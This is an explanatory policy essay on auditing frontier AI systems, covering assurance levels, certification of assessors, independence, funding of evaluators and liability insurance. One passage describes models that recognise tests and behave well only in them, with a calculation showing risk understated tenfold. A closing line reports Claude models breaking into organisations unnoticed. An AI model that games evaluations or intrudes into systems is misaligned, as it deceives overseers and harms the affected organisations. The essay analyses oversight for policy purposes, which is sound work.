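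In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company, including its internal use of models. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically possible yet.

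The levels would stop a developer from presenting a brief test as a full audit. A reader who knows that an audit reached only AAL-1 would know that it probably would not have uncovered something the company had hidden. Each finding would also come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions changed. The assessed limits for a drone flight or a nuclear plant work the same way.

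Brundage and colleagues also recommend a programme to accredit auditors, with tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" like the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the work well but would also gain from more demand for it.

### Britain's attempt to build a profession

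In Britain people usually call this work AI assurance. In July 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published a report on how it might become a profession (summarised in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*). The institute found no generally accepted standards for assessing AI systems and no agreement on who should set them. Interviewees from several organisations thought their own organisation was best placed to lead.

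The institute argued that practitioners will never form a profession unless they agree on some core knowledge. But too rigid a list of that knowledge would miss new risks, and skills that work on today's systems may not be enough for the next ones. It suggested separating the skills for assessing general-purpose systems from those for narrower uses. It also thought customers and investors could encourage companies to pay for assurance voluntarily. Some interviewees doubted this, and one who worked on certifying audits thought the simplest way to build the profession was to make audits compulsory.

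Since then, more organisations have begun to sell certificates for products. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three schemes, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The first tests whether applications such as chatbots give correct and relevant answers. The second assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, and leads to a certificate. The third is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, and BSI cannot issue the formal certificate until it obtains official designation.

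These schemes assess the product or how a company manages its risks. They do not show what the assessor knows, so a customer has to trust BSI's judgement of its own staff.

### Is there settled knowledge to examine?

Certifying individual assessors makes sense if the field has settled knowledge to test, if an exam identifies people who can apply it, if enough people pass to do the work, and if certified assessors can report unfavorable findings.

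Evaluators say little is settled about how to test AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers cannot yet properly evaluate even the simplest systems, and that results are less accurate for several models working together than for one model.

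Models also increasingly recognise tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real sessions, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test sessions, an assessor would expect to see this many failures:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

The true rate would produce 20. The assessor could apply the best current methods correctly and still report a risk ten times too low.

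According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's registry bill "premature" and warned that a registry without standards for judging auditors would create distrust. The chamber represents businesses, some of which might have to pay for audits, but the Ada Lovelace Institute also found that settled standards were lacking.

The field has some reliable knowledge. Assessors know how to check that a test network is sealed, how many sessions they need to detect a failure that occurs at a given rate, and why a monitor should not see a model's justifications for its actions. Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. An exam on this knowledge would keep out people who don't know the basics, but passing it would not show that someone can tell whether a new model is safe.

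### Would an examination pick out good assessors?

No single person has all the skills needed to assess an AI system. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Jefferson Public Radio describes, list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and add that audits should examine the company's internal incentives. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may know nothing about network security. A general certificate would mislead clients about both kinds of work, so separate endorsements for each speciality make more sense, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

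As with fire risk assessors, a practical examination would be better than a written one, because many people who could recite the rules about isolation might still trust what a test's prompt says about it. The examiner could recreate one of the faulty cybersecurity tests of 2026 and give candidates a day to find the fault.

This would measure whether assessors check what they are told, but not whether they can invent a test for a danger nobody has seen. That skill shows up over years of work, and an employer or a client who reads the assessor's past reports can probably judge it better than an examiner can.

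### Would enough people pass?

The pool is small, but the number of assessors needed depends on what a regulator requires. Suppose the six companies that signed the September pledge each release eight major models a year. Every release needs tests in four fields, and each test takes five people 20 business days:

6 × 8 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 19,200 working days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 87 people. A few dozen organisations could plausibly supply them, even if a fair number failed the examination. But releases cluster and evaluators get short notice, so many of the 87 would have to be free in the same fortnight. Requiring independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, as California's expert group proposes, would take many times more people. If the requirement also covered customers' applications, the shortage would be more like the one at Los Alamos.

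Strict independence rules further shrink the pool of qualified assessors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British assurance consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the developers in their careers. California's 12-month limit is a reasonable compromise because it applies only to people who had material responsibility for the matter they would audit. A lifetime ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

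### Could they report bad news?

An AI assessor who could lose a certificate for approving a dangerous system might have a reason to refuse, as a blaster does, but only if the developer needed the assessor's signature. In California, a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can go without an audit, because neither law requires one.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry law, has heard from evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in".

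An assessor can have a conflict of interest without being paid for an audit. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and free computing, which it says give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies. It also discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A certificate of competence would not remove any of these ties.

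### Who should pay the evaluators

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, they can look for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

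Pooled funding would stop a developer from rewarding a favourable report with another contract. But developers with seats on the fund's board could influence which evaluators get the money, and developers would still control access. METR takes no fees and still feels the pressure, so a fund would do little for evaluators in its position unless the law also required developers to give them access.

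State licensing could help evaluators get access, because a state that licenses evaluators and assigns them to developers can also require the developers to cooperate. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs.

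CAISI's troubles suggest that governments would struggle to hire and keep the experts they need to judge evaluators. California also has a conflict of interest, because it is home to some of the largest AI companies and might hesitate to send them its toughest auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements prevent assessments done for show. Both could be right, since a detailed requirement can rule out a four-day test without making people inside the company more receptive to the result.

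*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would be better than the IVO proposals, under which developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. An insurer would have its own money at stake in the quality of the risk assessment. If it underestimated the risk, it would lose money paying for harm the developer caused, and if it overestimated the risk, it would lose customers to a competitor.

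That incentive weakens for the worst accidents. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is:

$50 billion × 1/1,000 = $50 million a year

The insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it has little reason to insist on a safeguard that costs $5 million, even though the safeguard would be worth ten times its cost to the public if it removed the risk. A higher policy limit would help, but only as far as insurers are willing to raise it. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks.

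Insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few claims involving AI. They pay only if a victim notices the harm and can trace it. At least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the intrusion. Insurers would also have to hire people who can judge an AI system, from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.
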